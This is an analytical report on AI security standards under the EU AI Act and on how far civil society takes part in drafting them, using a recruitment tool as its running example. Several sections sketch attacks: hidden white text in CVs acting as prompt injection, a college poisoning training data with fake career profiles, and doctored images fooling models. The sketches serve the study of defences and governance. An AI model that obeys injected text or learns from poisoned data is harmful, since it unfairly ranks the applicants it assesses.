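EN 304 223 is a European standard on AI security, but it is not a harmonised standard because the European Commission did not request it. The Commission explained to the Ombudsman that its request for AI Act standards went to CEN and CENELEC. EN 304 223 therefore does not qualify for citation in the Official Journal, even though one of the three recognised European standards organisations adopted it and national bodies have to publish it. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under "Directives or regulations".

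The Commission could send ETSI a request, but the current text would probably not pass the Commission's review. It has no annex matching its clauses to the law, and it mentions the AI Act only to explain how its roles relate to the Act's providers and deployers. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should also concern the product and not the company's competence, but ETSI's entire first principle is about training staff.

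A deeper problem is that ETSI tells operators to choose their defences by weighing several considerations, including the cost of implementation, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable for a company protecting its own trade secrets, but in recruitment the employer would be deciding how much risk applicants have to tolerate. The AI Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company's risk tolerance is a poor guide to how much protection they need.

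A provider may still use EN 304 223 when it explains to an authority how it meets Article 15.

### Two international standards

ISO/IEC 27090 is the closest international counterpart. It was at the preparatory stage when ENISA published its gap study in 2023, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the final version on 14 October. It applies to organisations of every size that develop or use AI, and its stated aim is to help them understand the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them.

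According to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft, membership inference and prompt injection. It gives each about a page, explaining how the attack works, what it can do to an organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex matches attacks to stages of an AI system's life cycle and to the assets they target. Another covers federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

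IsecT also criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The standard addresses threats that worry the owner of an AI system, but not those that worry users or third parties. JTC 21's draft has a similar bias in its note on harm to an organisation.

The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but ISO/IEC 27090 would be a poor candidate for a presumption of conformity. It gives advice, and a presumption needs requirements that a provider can meet or fail to meet. For the same reason, an auditor would have little to certify. The hiring company's engineers could still use it as a handbook, for example to check whether they have overlooked a type of attack.

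ISO/IEC 42001 does lead to certificates, but AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* stresses that they cover the management system. A freelance developer can have their business certified, though the certificate doesn't cover their personal competence. Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it is limited because nobody has to test the product.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's quality-management duty, but a company that already has the certificate need not start again. The draft of EN 18286, the European quality-management standard, includes an annex showing which of its clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001. Another annex covers consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, which suggests what the Commission wanted from a European text.

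### NIST's guidelines and the industry lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, has organised its work on AI security in three layers, from a taxonomy of attacks to lists of defences. Only the taxonomy, which names attacks and mitigations, is finished. It gives each attack an identifier so that other documents can refer to it without describing it again. NIST released the current edition on 24 March 2025, according to its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). A standard that ETSI adopted nearly nine months later still cites the 2023 edition.

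The middle layer is a profile, which adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to a particular field. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) follows the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each function, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The hiring company would mostly need the advice on securing AI systems. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May.

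An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST's project page for the profile is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST is still reviewing the comments and has not published a new draft. It did not alter what it had already published, so anyone searching for these documents should try both names.

The third layer comes closest to a checklist. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an "overlay" selects and adapts controls from it for a particular situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists planned overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. NIST therefore plans separate guidance on agents, which have no heading of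 their own in JTC 21's draft.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI and explained how its staff choose the controls. They match each attack in the taxonomy to controls that counter it, identify which controls an organisation with ordinary, "moderate" security should already have, and then adapt the selection to the specific use.

One of the two uses in the outline is recruitment, in which an employer uses AI to scan résumés, predict which candidates will succeed and do the first screening, then updates the model after interviews and hires. The proposed controls include checking inputs, filtering outputs and restricting inputs to "trusted sources and approved formats". An employer cannot accept résumés only from people it trusts, since most applicants are strangers. It could require a format without invisible text, though that might inconvenience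 honest applicants.

NIST has not released a draft of its overlay on generative AI, which would be at least as relevant to a tool built on a large language model. The agency planned to publish a full draft of the first overlay by the end of June 2026, but in October its project page still listed the January outline as the latest version. It hopes to finish the series in 2027. NIST does not need the votes of 34 national bodies, so slow consensus-building in Europe cannot be the only reason AI security standards are late.

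All of this is voluntary. NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as suit them. It does not issue certificates for following them, and they have no special status under the AI Act. A customer could make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

Industry lists have even less formal standing, yet much of the official work draws on them. ETSI cites OWASP's AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and the mitigations in ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, under five. ETSI also refers to documents from Google, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia and OpenAI. Such lists are useful to engineers because their publishers can revise them without a formal vote. For example, OWASP's list of the main risks for agents was available before JTC 21's experts could take account of it. However, no authority has to accept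 a list as proof of anything, and a company choosing its own can pick one that leaves out its weak points.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The hiring company may also be able to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. This spares manufacturers from proving the same product's security twice. The company still has to meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

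Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets three conditions. The product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must both meet that law's essential security requirements. The declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The third condition limits how much work this shortcut saves. For example, a company that makes a face-recognition door lock might satisfy the general rules with encrypted connections, safe default settings and regular updates. If the lock is also a high-risk AI system, the company still has to show that a printed photograph or a pair of patterned glasses will not open the door. It needs evidence about attacks on the model to show this, and JTC 21's standard would be an obvious way to produce that evidence.

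The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles for managing security from design to decommissioning. More than 30 standards are in preparation, many for particular kinds of product. The Commission's examples include locks, routers, browsers and password managers, and its announcement does not mention AI. Like the AI Act's standards, the published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it.

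In February 2025, the Commission asked all three European standards organisations, including ETSI, to write harmonised standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of that Act, the standards ETSI writes in response may help a provider comply with the AI Act, even though ETSI's own standard on AI security does not count towards compliance.

Whether the hiring company can use this route depends partly on how it sells the tool. A program that employers install is a product with digital elements, but a service they open in a browser may not be. The law covers remote data processing only when it supports a function of a product, such as online storage for a security camera's footage.

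### General-purpose models

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists or is in development. The AI Act allows for such standards, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

The security commitments in the code apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code's safety and security chapter requires a company that signs up to define a security goal by naming the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The company must then choose measures that achieve the goal, such as restricting access to the model's parameters,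 screening staff who work with them and having independent experts review its defences.

The commitments are mainly about theft. Someone who copies the parameters of a powerful model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the harm could reach far beyond the company. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, because stealing it would give an attacker little that is new.

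This helps the hiring company only indirectly. If the company builds its tool on a large general-purpose model, the code gives some assurance that nobody has tampered with or stolen the model at the developer's end. The code does not oblige the developer to stop white text in a CV from changing a ranking. Under Article 15, whoever sells the recruitment tool remains responsible for that.

### The documents side by side

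| Document | Author | Content | Effect under the AI Act | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | 13 principles for the whole life cycle | No presumption | Assessment with the help of TS 104 216 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Advice on at least a dozen threats | No presumption | Little to audit, since it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Management of AI in an organisation | Unsuitable for Article 17, according to the Commission | Certificate for the management system |
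| Profile and overlays | NIST | Security outcomes and controls, still in draft | None | The organisation's own choice |
| Cyber Resilience Act standards | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | Security of digital products | Can support compliance with Article 15, under conditions | Self-assessment or, for some products, an outside assessor |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, at the Commission's invitation | Security of the most capable general-purpose models | No presumption | Supervision by the Commission's AI Office |

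### Poisoned data in three of the documents

Suppose the hiring company trains its tool partly on career profiles from public websites. A private college plants thousands of fake profiles in which its graduates are always promoted, and the tool learns to favour its graduates. ETSI, ISO/IEC and NIST each offer the company a different kind of help.

ETSI concentrates on record-keeping, warning that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Developers must therefore document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection. If a website later announces that fake profiles appeared on it in March, the developer can check whether it collected pages from that site after they appeared. The British code contains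 the same provision, word for word.

Records do not keep the fake profiles out of the data, but ETSI also requires developers to check and clean it, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It recommends that operators check their logs for signs of poisoning. ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training data, so the term excludes tampering with a document that the tool consults during use. JTC 21's broader definition covers such tampering.

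ISO/IEC 27090 explains poisoning attacks and advises on how to detect and mitigate them. IsecT gives the example of someone who injects false information to damage a competitor's AI system. An engineer who has never dealt with poisoning would probably learn more from this than from ETSI's requirement to keep records. But the advice is optional, so a manager could decide that it costs too much and not follow it.

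The defence in NIST's outline consists of general controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. The proposed controls include provenance (where components and data come from) and restricting inputs to trusted sources. Each control would list the identifiers of the attacks it counters and the phase in which it applies. In NIST's recruitment example, an insider could also poison the model, because the employer updates it with the results of interviews and hires. A recruiter could enter false results, and the outline's "least privilege" control would limit how many people can do that.

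If the company had used only trusted sources, it might never have collected the college's profiles. But it would also have left out honest people whose careers appear only on websites it had not approved, and the tool might then rank applicants like them less accurately. Under ETSI's approach, those people stay in the data, but the company has to find the fake profiles later, possibly after the tool has ranked thousands of applicants.

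## Who takes part in the drafting

A charity that advises job-seekers might want the European cybersecurity standard to require makers of hiring tools to count a lost interview as a harm. To pursue this, the charity would need permission to join the work, someone to attend the meetings with enough time and knowledge to propose wording that engineers accept, and a vote or an ally with one. Many groups have only some of these, and people who disagree about whether civil society "takes part" in AI standards are often talking about different ones.

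### Admission, attendance, contribution and votes

In CEN and CENELEC, the four Annex III organisations can join any technical committee or working group without applying. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report supported by the three European standards organisations, explains that the four sit in committees as observers and in working groups as experts with equal rights. The working groups write the text, so an expert from the consumer organisation ANEC has the same formal rights in drafting as an expert from Microsoft. The four can also file a formal opinion on a draft at the public enquiry or the final vote. National bodies can see from the opinion where consumers or trade unions stand, but it does not count towards the result.

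Other groups have to apply. A rights organisation can become a partner or liaison organisation if it meets conditions on expertise or representativeness. According to ANEC, partners and liaison organisations can read working documents, submit technical contributions and comment on drafts, mostly as observers. A rights organisation can also join its national standards body and ask for a nomination to JTC 21, which brings it closest to a vote because the national committee decides how the country votes. Companies have no vote of their own either. Microsoft, like a rights organisation, would have to persuade a national committee, but it can try in every country where it has an office.

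At ISO and IEC, an outside organisation must apply to each committee separately. The committee's national members vote on the application, and there is no deadline for dealing with it. Some committees have rejected applications from ECOS, ETUC and SBS. An organisation accepted as a liaison can comment on drafts but has no right to vote or file a formal opinion. In January 2025 ANEC had 25 liaisons with ISO and seven with IEC, while ETUC had 14 with ISO and none with IEC. ISO estimates that consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in its technical bodies.

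Weak access at ISO and IEC also affects European law. ECOS and its partners report that about 40% of the CEN and CENELEC documents cited in support of EU legislation are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC publications. When ISO or IEC leads a joint project, the Annex III organisations can comment during the European enquiry, but they cannot attend the international meetings where those comments are settled. This restriction does not apply to the cybersecurity draft for the AI Act, which is a European project.

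ETSI lets organisations join directly, without going through a national body. This should help civil society, though ECOS and its partners left ETSI out of their analysis and called the possibilities there "largely unexplored". It also helps companies. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, describes ETSI as generally more open to individual foreign companies, and links this to the Commission's decision to leave ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards.

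| Route | Admission | Contribution | Vote on the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III organisation in CEN-CENELEC | By right | Drafting in working groups, formal opinions | No |
| Partner or liaison organisation in CEN-CENELEC | On application | Technical contributions and comments | No |
| Member of a national committee | Depends on the country, often for a fee | National comments, possible nomination as an expert | Through the national position |
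| Liaison with ISO or IEC | Separate vote in each committee | Comments on drafts | No |
| Direct member of ETSI | On application | Technical work | Not on standards the Commission requests |

### Two counts of one committee

The best-known count of JTC 21's members is in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others had described in posts as members and a few more from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people they found, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 fall outside these four groups.

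The committee's task group on inclusiveness also launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about members' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. ETUC (2025), which chairs the task group, reported that the survey closed at the end of that month. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no percentages and did not say how many people had answered. The full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

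The apparent contradiction between the two results could come entirely from the word "independents". A self-employed consultant may well choose that label in a questionnaire, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry. If seven of its 24 consultants had called themselves independent, and the 29 unclassified people also belonged outside industry, the same 143 people would have produced the Commission's result. If all 24 had called themselves independent, the share outside companies would have been 62%.

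Consultants are hard to classify because they do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak in countries where the companies have no office, but other consultants may have no such client. Small firms are also hard to classify. ETUC lists SBS under civil society in its newsletter, so an expert from a small software company might count as civil society in one survey and as industry in another.

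The samples differ too. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57. With exactly 200 members, the share of companies and consultancies could have been from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing people were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but that seems too confident, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee. The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction, since people who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer it.

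The committee may also have changed between the two counts. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives its size as more than 300 experts. In January 2025 the Commission still wrote that industry "represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures then.

Company employees were clearly the largest group that Corporate Europe Observatory identified, but whether industry has a majority depends on whether consultants are counted as industry. Neither count measures how much work each person does. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write standards. Another expert described people from seven countries who all voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, so nobody can check their accounts, but a headcount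 would miss this kind of influence.

About 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The organisations there included ANEC, ETUC, SBS, the non-profit ForHumanity, Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and the 5Rights Foundation (which works on children's rights online). People from SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, attended as members of their national delegations. ETUC listed the organisations that attended but not how many people each sent.

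### The national committees that vote

The make-up of the national committees arguably matters more, because they control the votes. Some national bodies publish lists of their members, so these figures are more reliable than those from a LinkedIn search. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats in the French, British and Dutch AI committees. In France, 4% of the members came from civil society and 18% were academics and researchers. In Britain, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

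These figures cover only three of the 34 countries that vote, and the others may differ. But they cast doubt on the idea that civil society can make up for its lack of a vote at European level by working through the national bodies, because two people out of 89 can hardly expect to determine a position, even if they can argue for it.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed, not an employer's. Their influence is less direct and comes from usually having the time to prepare, knowing the other delegations and being listened to when the committee forms its position. A JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

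### What the experts themselves report

The closest look at JTC 21 from inside is Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*. She and the sociologist Hélène Herman attended the committee's meetings and interviewed 16 of its experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could pay for several people. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for the work.

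A team can divide up the drafts, attend simultaneous meetings and prepare a common position, while a lone expert from a charity cannot follow every working group. This difference would remain even if both sides had the same number of organisations on the committee.

Across these divisions, the interviewees agreed that the procedures were hard to understand and that too few experts were available. On other questions, their views depended on their employer, their background and how long they had worked in standardisation. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each view is, but they are good evidence of how the work differs between kinds of participant.

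An earlier study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), came to similar conclusions. It drew on interviews with experts, mainly from JTC 21's working groups, and a workshop for civil society organisations. Most of the experts saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it takes, the opaque and complex process, and the dominance of industry. The institute acknowledged that its sample was small. Few people at the workshop felt confident enough to contribute actively, because they knew too little about European standardisation and AI. This weakened the study as a survey of opinion, but it also illustrated how hard it is for civil society organisations to take part.

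The 2023 study describes the committee before the AI Act became law. Gornet's interviews suggest that the shortage of time and money continued afterwards. However, some people may have been interviewed for both, and some later papers add little evidence of their own. For example, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) contains the same contrast between well-staffed multinationals and struggling non-profits, but cites a 2019 work by Cuccuru for it.

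### Why taking part is difficult

The most obvious obstacle is time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering her members' feedback while taking part in meetings is "a full-time job". Many organisations also have to hire an expert because nobody on their staff has the right knowledge. A company can recover that salary, since a standard close to its existing practice saves it money later, but a consumer group can't because it sells no AI systems.

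Experts usually also pay their own travel and hotel costs. JTC 21 has met in Dublin, Bath, Turin, Stavanger, Copenhagen and Winterthur since early 2024. People could attend the Stavanger meeting online, but they would have missed the informal conversations. International meetings can be much further away. The ISO and IEC committee on AI, for example, met in Delhi in April 2025.

Many national bodies also charge a membership fee. The *STAND Newsletter* (2024) of the union confederation ETUC describes a letter in which the leaders of Belgian environmental, social and consumer organisations asked their economy minister to get the national standards body to remove this barrier. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer federation BEUC, called the system "a business-oriented model". Even a single fee may make a small charity hesitate, whereas a multinational can easily pay fees in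 several countries.

The procedure itself is another obstacle. A member of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents, whereas some colleagues had worked on standards for twenty years and knew "the code by heart". Newcomers must learn which comments count as technical, which words create a requirement and when they can still reopen a decision.

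To help write a cybersecurity standard, the charity would also need to know how losing an interview harms an applicant and how to turn that harm into a requirement that a tester can check. An employment lawyer may understand only the harm, and a security engineer may know only how to write the requirement. Ideally one person would have both kinds of knowledge, but such people are expensive to hire.

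Who takes part also depends on the country. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 governments that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standardisation. Four had one for all these groups. Among the national standards bodies, 57% gave small firms and societal groups permanent places in their governing or advisory structures and 27% had no such arrangement, though a place on an advisory board is not the same as a place on the AI committee.

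The Annex III organisations also depend on these national arrangements. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that these organisations believe fragmented national participation damages their influence in Europe. ANEC can convince everyone in a working group and still lose the vote if no consumer representative sits on the national committees that later review the draft.

### Funding and posts

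The EU pays the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, of which the AI Act is a small part. ETUC's experts, for example, also follow standards on machinery, workplace safety, raw materials and human resources.

| Organisation | Average EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| ANEC (consumers) | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups, co-chair of the inclusiveness task group |
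| ECOS (environment) | €833,000 | Follows the work but is less active |
| ETUC (workers) | €366,000 | Chair of the inclusiveness task group, active in several working groups |
| SBS (small firms) | €1.65 million | Head of Working Group 2 |

SBS receives the largest amount and the trade unions the smallest. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation law found that EU funding mostly covers the four organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, because an organisation that can afford only one expert will have low costs, and a grant may cover those without paying for a second expert.

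SBS holds the most powerful of the posts, head of Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The head has considerable say over when the group has reached consensus. But SBS represents small companies, some of which will sell high-risk AI and may prefer requirements that are cheaper to meet. A five-person software firm and a rejected applicant could easily disagree about how much testing the hiring tool needs.

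Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC and Cezara Popovici of ANEC chair the inclusiveness task group. Popovici's appointment appeared in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the task group publishes. The group proposes ways to broaden participation but does not write standards. In the leadership posts listed by the Commission, no one from ANEC, ECOS or ETUC heads a group that writes them. Academics have done somewhat better, with James Davenport of the University of Bath heading Working Group 3, which covers data and bias. In his slides for a talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport asks for more input and advises people to seek a nomination from their national body.

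Organisations without a post or a vote can still do detailed work on the drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's task force on AI standards met on 13 June 2025 to review the drafts on quality management and risk management, then sent Working Group 2 a single set of comments. The working group has to deal with such comments along with everyone else's. There is no public record of how many of ETUC's proposals it accepted.

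### Who works on the security standards

Few members of Working Group 5 are publicly known apart from its head, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, and the co-editor Rob van der Veer of OWASP. ANEC has experts in every working group, so it must have at least one there, but the European Commission says only that its experts "follow" the main standards, which could mean anything from listening to drafting. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the rest of the membership, so outsiders cannot tell what share comes from civil society or independent security research.

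OWASP is the clearest case of security expertise from outside the large AI companies, and it has contributed directly to the text through van der Veer. However, it represents people who build and test secure software, and nobody has asked it to speak for applicants or patients. An OWASP expert may know how to stop hidden text in a CV but have no view on how many applicants can lose an interview before the defence counts as inadequate.

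Trade unions probably come closest to representing job applicants. ETUC is active in several working groups, but the Commission does not say whether Working Group 5 is one of them. The Commission also names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants in JTC 21, without saying which groups they work in. Their interests in children's rights, equality and biased algorithms are more likely to draw them to groups other than Working Group 5, especially if each can spare only one or two people.

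Even less is known about ETSI's committee on securing AI. ETUC reported in June 2025 that Working Group 5 cooperates with it, but named none of the committee's members, and it is unclear whether any consumer, labour or rights organisation takes part. The faulty definition of "affected entities" remained in ETSI's standard after the public enquiry. Anyone reading the text on behalf of a rejected applicant could easily spot the mistake, so perhaps nobody did so, although someone may have objected without success.

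## The arguments for and against a larger role for civil society

To influence the cybersecurity standard, the charity that advises job-seekers would need money, an expert and a seat, and someone has to justify giving it those things. Consumer groups, campaigners and legal scholars have made the case in different ways. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Harmonised standards have legal effects.
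2. Writing a security standard involves choices of value.
3. The people whom these choices affect have little representation among those who make them.
4. If they took part, the standard would be better or more legitimate.

The conclusion is that participation should be wider.

Few people defend this whole argument in one place. Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint to the Ombudsman mainly on legal effects and industry dominance. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued for the first three premises in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), when the Act was still a proposal. The fourth has supporters in think tanks and in JTC 21 itself.

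Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still be wrong, because a seat on a committee may not be the best way to protect people. Some consumer groups and scholars think legislators should make the value choices themselves.

### Legal effects

Since the James Elliott judgment, few have denied that a standard has legal effects once the Commission has cited it. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, gave these legal effects and the possible impact on fundamental rights as reasons to take the complaint seriously.

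The European Commission replies that a draft has no legal effect before citation. Companies may ignore the finished standard and comply with the law in another way. On this view, drafting is private work, and officials protect the public later by checking the result.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that companies have much choice about following harmonised standards. Doing so is cheaper and safer than interpreting the law's general requirements, which are often unsuitable for direct use. They cite the legal scholar Harm Schepel, who called the idea that such standards are voluntary "pure fiction". In their view, the standards bodies would arguably make the rules that matter in practice.

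The Commission's point about timing is correct but does not help the charity much. By the time the legal effect begins, the text is final, and the charity can only hope that a member state or the European Parliament will object. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that even the Parliament has no binding veto.

Still, legal effects alone show that a public authority has to control the result, not that anyone is entitled to a seat. The Commission does exercise some control. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision that closed the inquiry on 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The case for giving the charity a seat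 must therefore rest on something this review may miss, such as whether the drafters gave enough weight to the interests of applicants.

### Engineering and values

One argument against a larger role for civil society is that security is a technical matter for experts to settle. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a white paper that takes a deliberately technical view, describes standards as a way to turn abstract values into requirements, tests and documents that others can audit and reproduce. For example, whether a filter catches white text in a CV is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on a vote among stakeholders.

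This objection is stronger for security than for other parts of the AI Act. People disagree about what makes a hiring tool's ranking fair, but almost everyone agrees that the tool should not obey hidden instructions.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius answer that even "technical" safety standards contain value-laden choices, such as how much risk is acceptable, which people have to make under uncertainty. They cite the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that evidence seldom settles a question completely, so someone has to decide how much is enough. In her view, that depends on whether accepting a false claim would do more harm than ignoring a true one.

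Suppose a hospital supplier tests its diagnostic model with 200 doctored X-rays and none of them fools it. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is then three divided by the number of tests, so the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 1.5%. With 2,000 tests and no successes, the limit would fall to 0.15%. But the extra tests might take months, during which patients would do without a tool that finds tumours earlier. A statistician can calculate both limits, but they don't determine how long patients should wait.

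*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with systems that do well on a specified measure at the expense of the goal behind it. A developer could tune a hiring tool to the injection tests listed in a standard and leave it open to injections worded slightly differently. The paper suggests that the consequences of choosing a technical metric may be harder to predict for AI than in other technical fields. It also raises the question of whether delegation to standards bodies gives affected citizens enough protection and means of redress.

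The engineer is right that a charity has little to contribute to much of the text, such as how to generate doctored X-rays or how to store test results. The value judgements are concentrated in a few places, such as the limits for acceptable risk and the list of assets, so a small organisation need not follow every clause. But it needs someone who can recognise those places, because drafters may present a value judgement as a technical parameter without noticing.

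### Industry's claim to the work

CEPS wrote in 2023 that private companies have more decision-making power in standardisation "by design", because national standards bodies consist mostly of companies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the vast majority of affected communities have no experience of standardisation and may have no organisation to represent them at EU level. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* also raises the concern that the standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms, but cites Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius for it.

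The Commission defends the central role of industry by arguing that translating legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would keep AI providers out of JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise it badly needs.

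A standards committee would struggle without the makers of hiring tools, who know which attacks occur in practice, how often their filters make mistakes and what a test costs. The makers also have their own reasons to want security, because few employers would buy a tool that leaks applicants' files.

However, this is an argument for including industry, and it leaves open who else should take part. The company that must follow a requirement knows the most about its cost but also gains the most if the requirement is weak. Its interests largely match those of applicants in preventing the theft of stored CVs, but they differ over how much to spend on a filter that mainly protects applicants.

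Experts in a product can still write standards that don't fit the law. ANEC and BEUC's joint position paper *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) quotes a European Commission report covering 2016 to 2020. The consultants who checked draft harmonised standards for the Commission gave a positive assessment in only 27.58% of cases across all sectors, mainly because the drafts did not fit EU law. Industry supplied most of the experts in those years too. The figure weakens the claim that the people who know the systems can write adequate standards alone, though it doesn't show that consumer groups would have done better.

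It is harder to say whether civil society represents the people affected. Job applicants did not elect ANEC or the 5Rights Foundation. The unions in ETUC have their own members, but a union may care more about people who already have jobs. Applicants also differ, since one may want thorough checks and another a quick answer.

The best reply is that these organisations have no vote in JTC 21. They want to raise facts and objections that the other experts have to answer, rather than decide for everyone, and that requires less of a mandate than voting. If they did get votes, they would need to explain better whom they speak for.

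### Two reasons for wanting more voices

The premise that participation improves a standard "or its legitimacy" combines two arguments that need different evidence. The democratic argument is that people who have to live with a rule should have a say in it, even if the text would be the same without them. The quality argument is that their participation leads to a standard that protects people better. If a closed committee of experts produced equally good standards, that would refute the quality argument but would not affect the democratic one.

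CEPS mainly makes the democratic argument, calling for "new forms of democratic accountability" through more effective civil society participation. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness makes both the democratic argument and the one about quality. In CEN-CENELEC's *Inclusiveness as a common objective in AI standardization*, it writes that involving societal groups will help standards reflect the needs of society and build trust in AI. But trust is a doubtful measure of quality or legitimacy, since people may trust a poor standard just because a consumer group attended the meetings.

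A common objection is that more participants would slow the writing of standards. Legislators postponed the rules for recruitment tools by 16 months, partly because the standards were missing, so job applicants must wait that much longer for the protection of Article 15. JTC 21's secretariat named consensus-building and inexperienced experts among the causes of the standards' delay, and newcomers from charities could add to both problems.

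However, there is no evidence that civil society caused the delay so far. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the late standards, but did not blame participation. ANEC and BEUC point out that a negative assessment by the Commission's consultants also causes delay, because the drafters then have to correct the text. An objection that a charity raises early may take an hour of a meeting, while the same objection at the public enquiry could force the working group to reopen several clauses.

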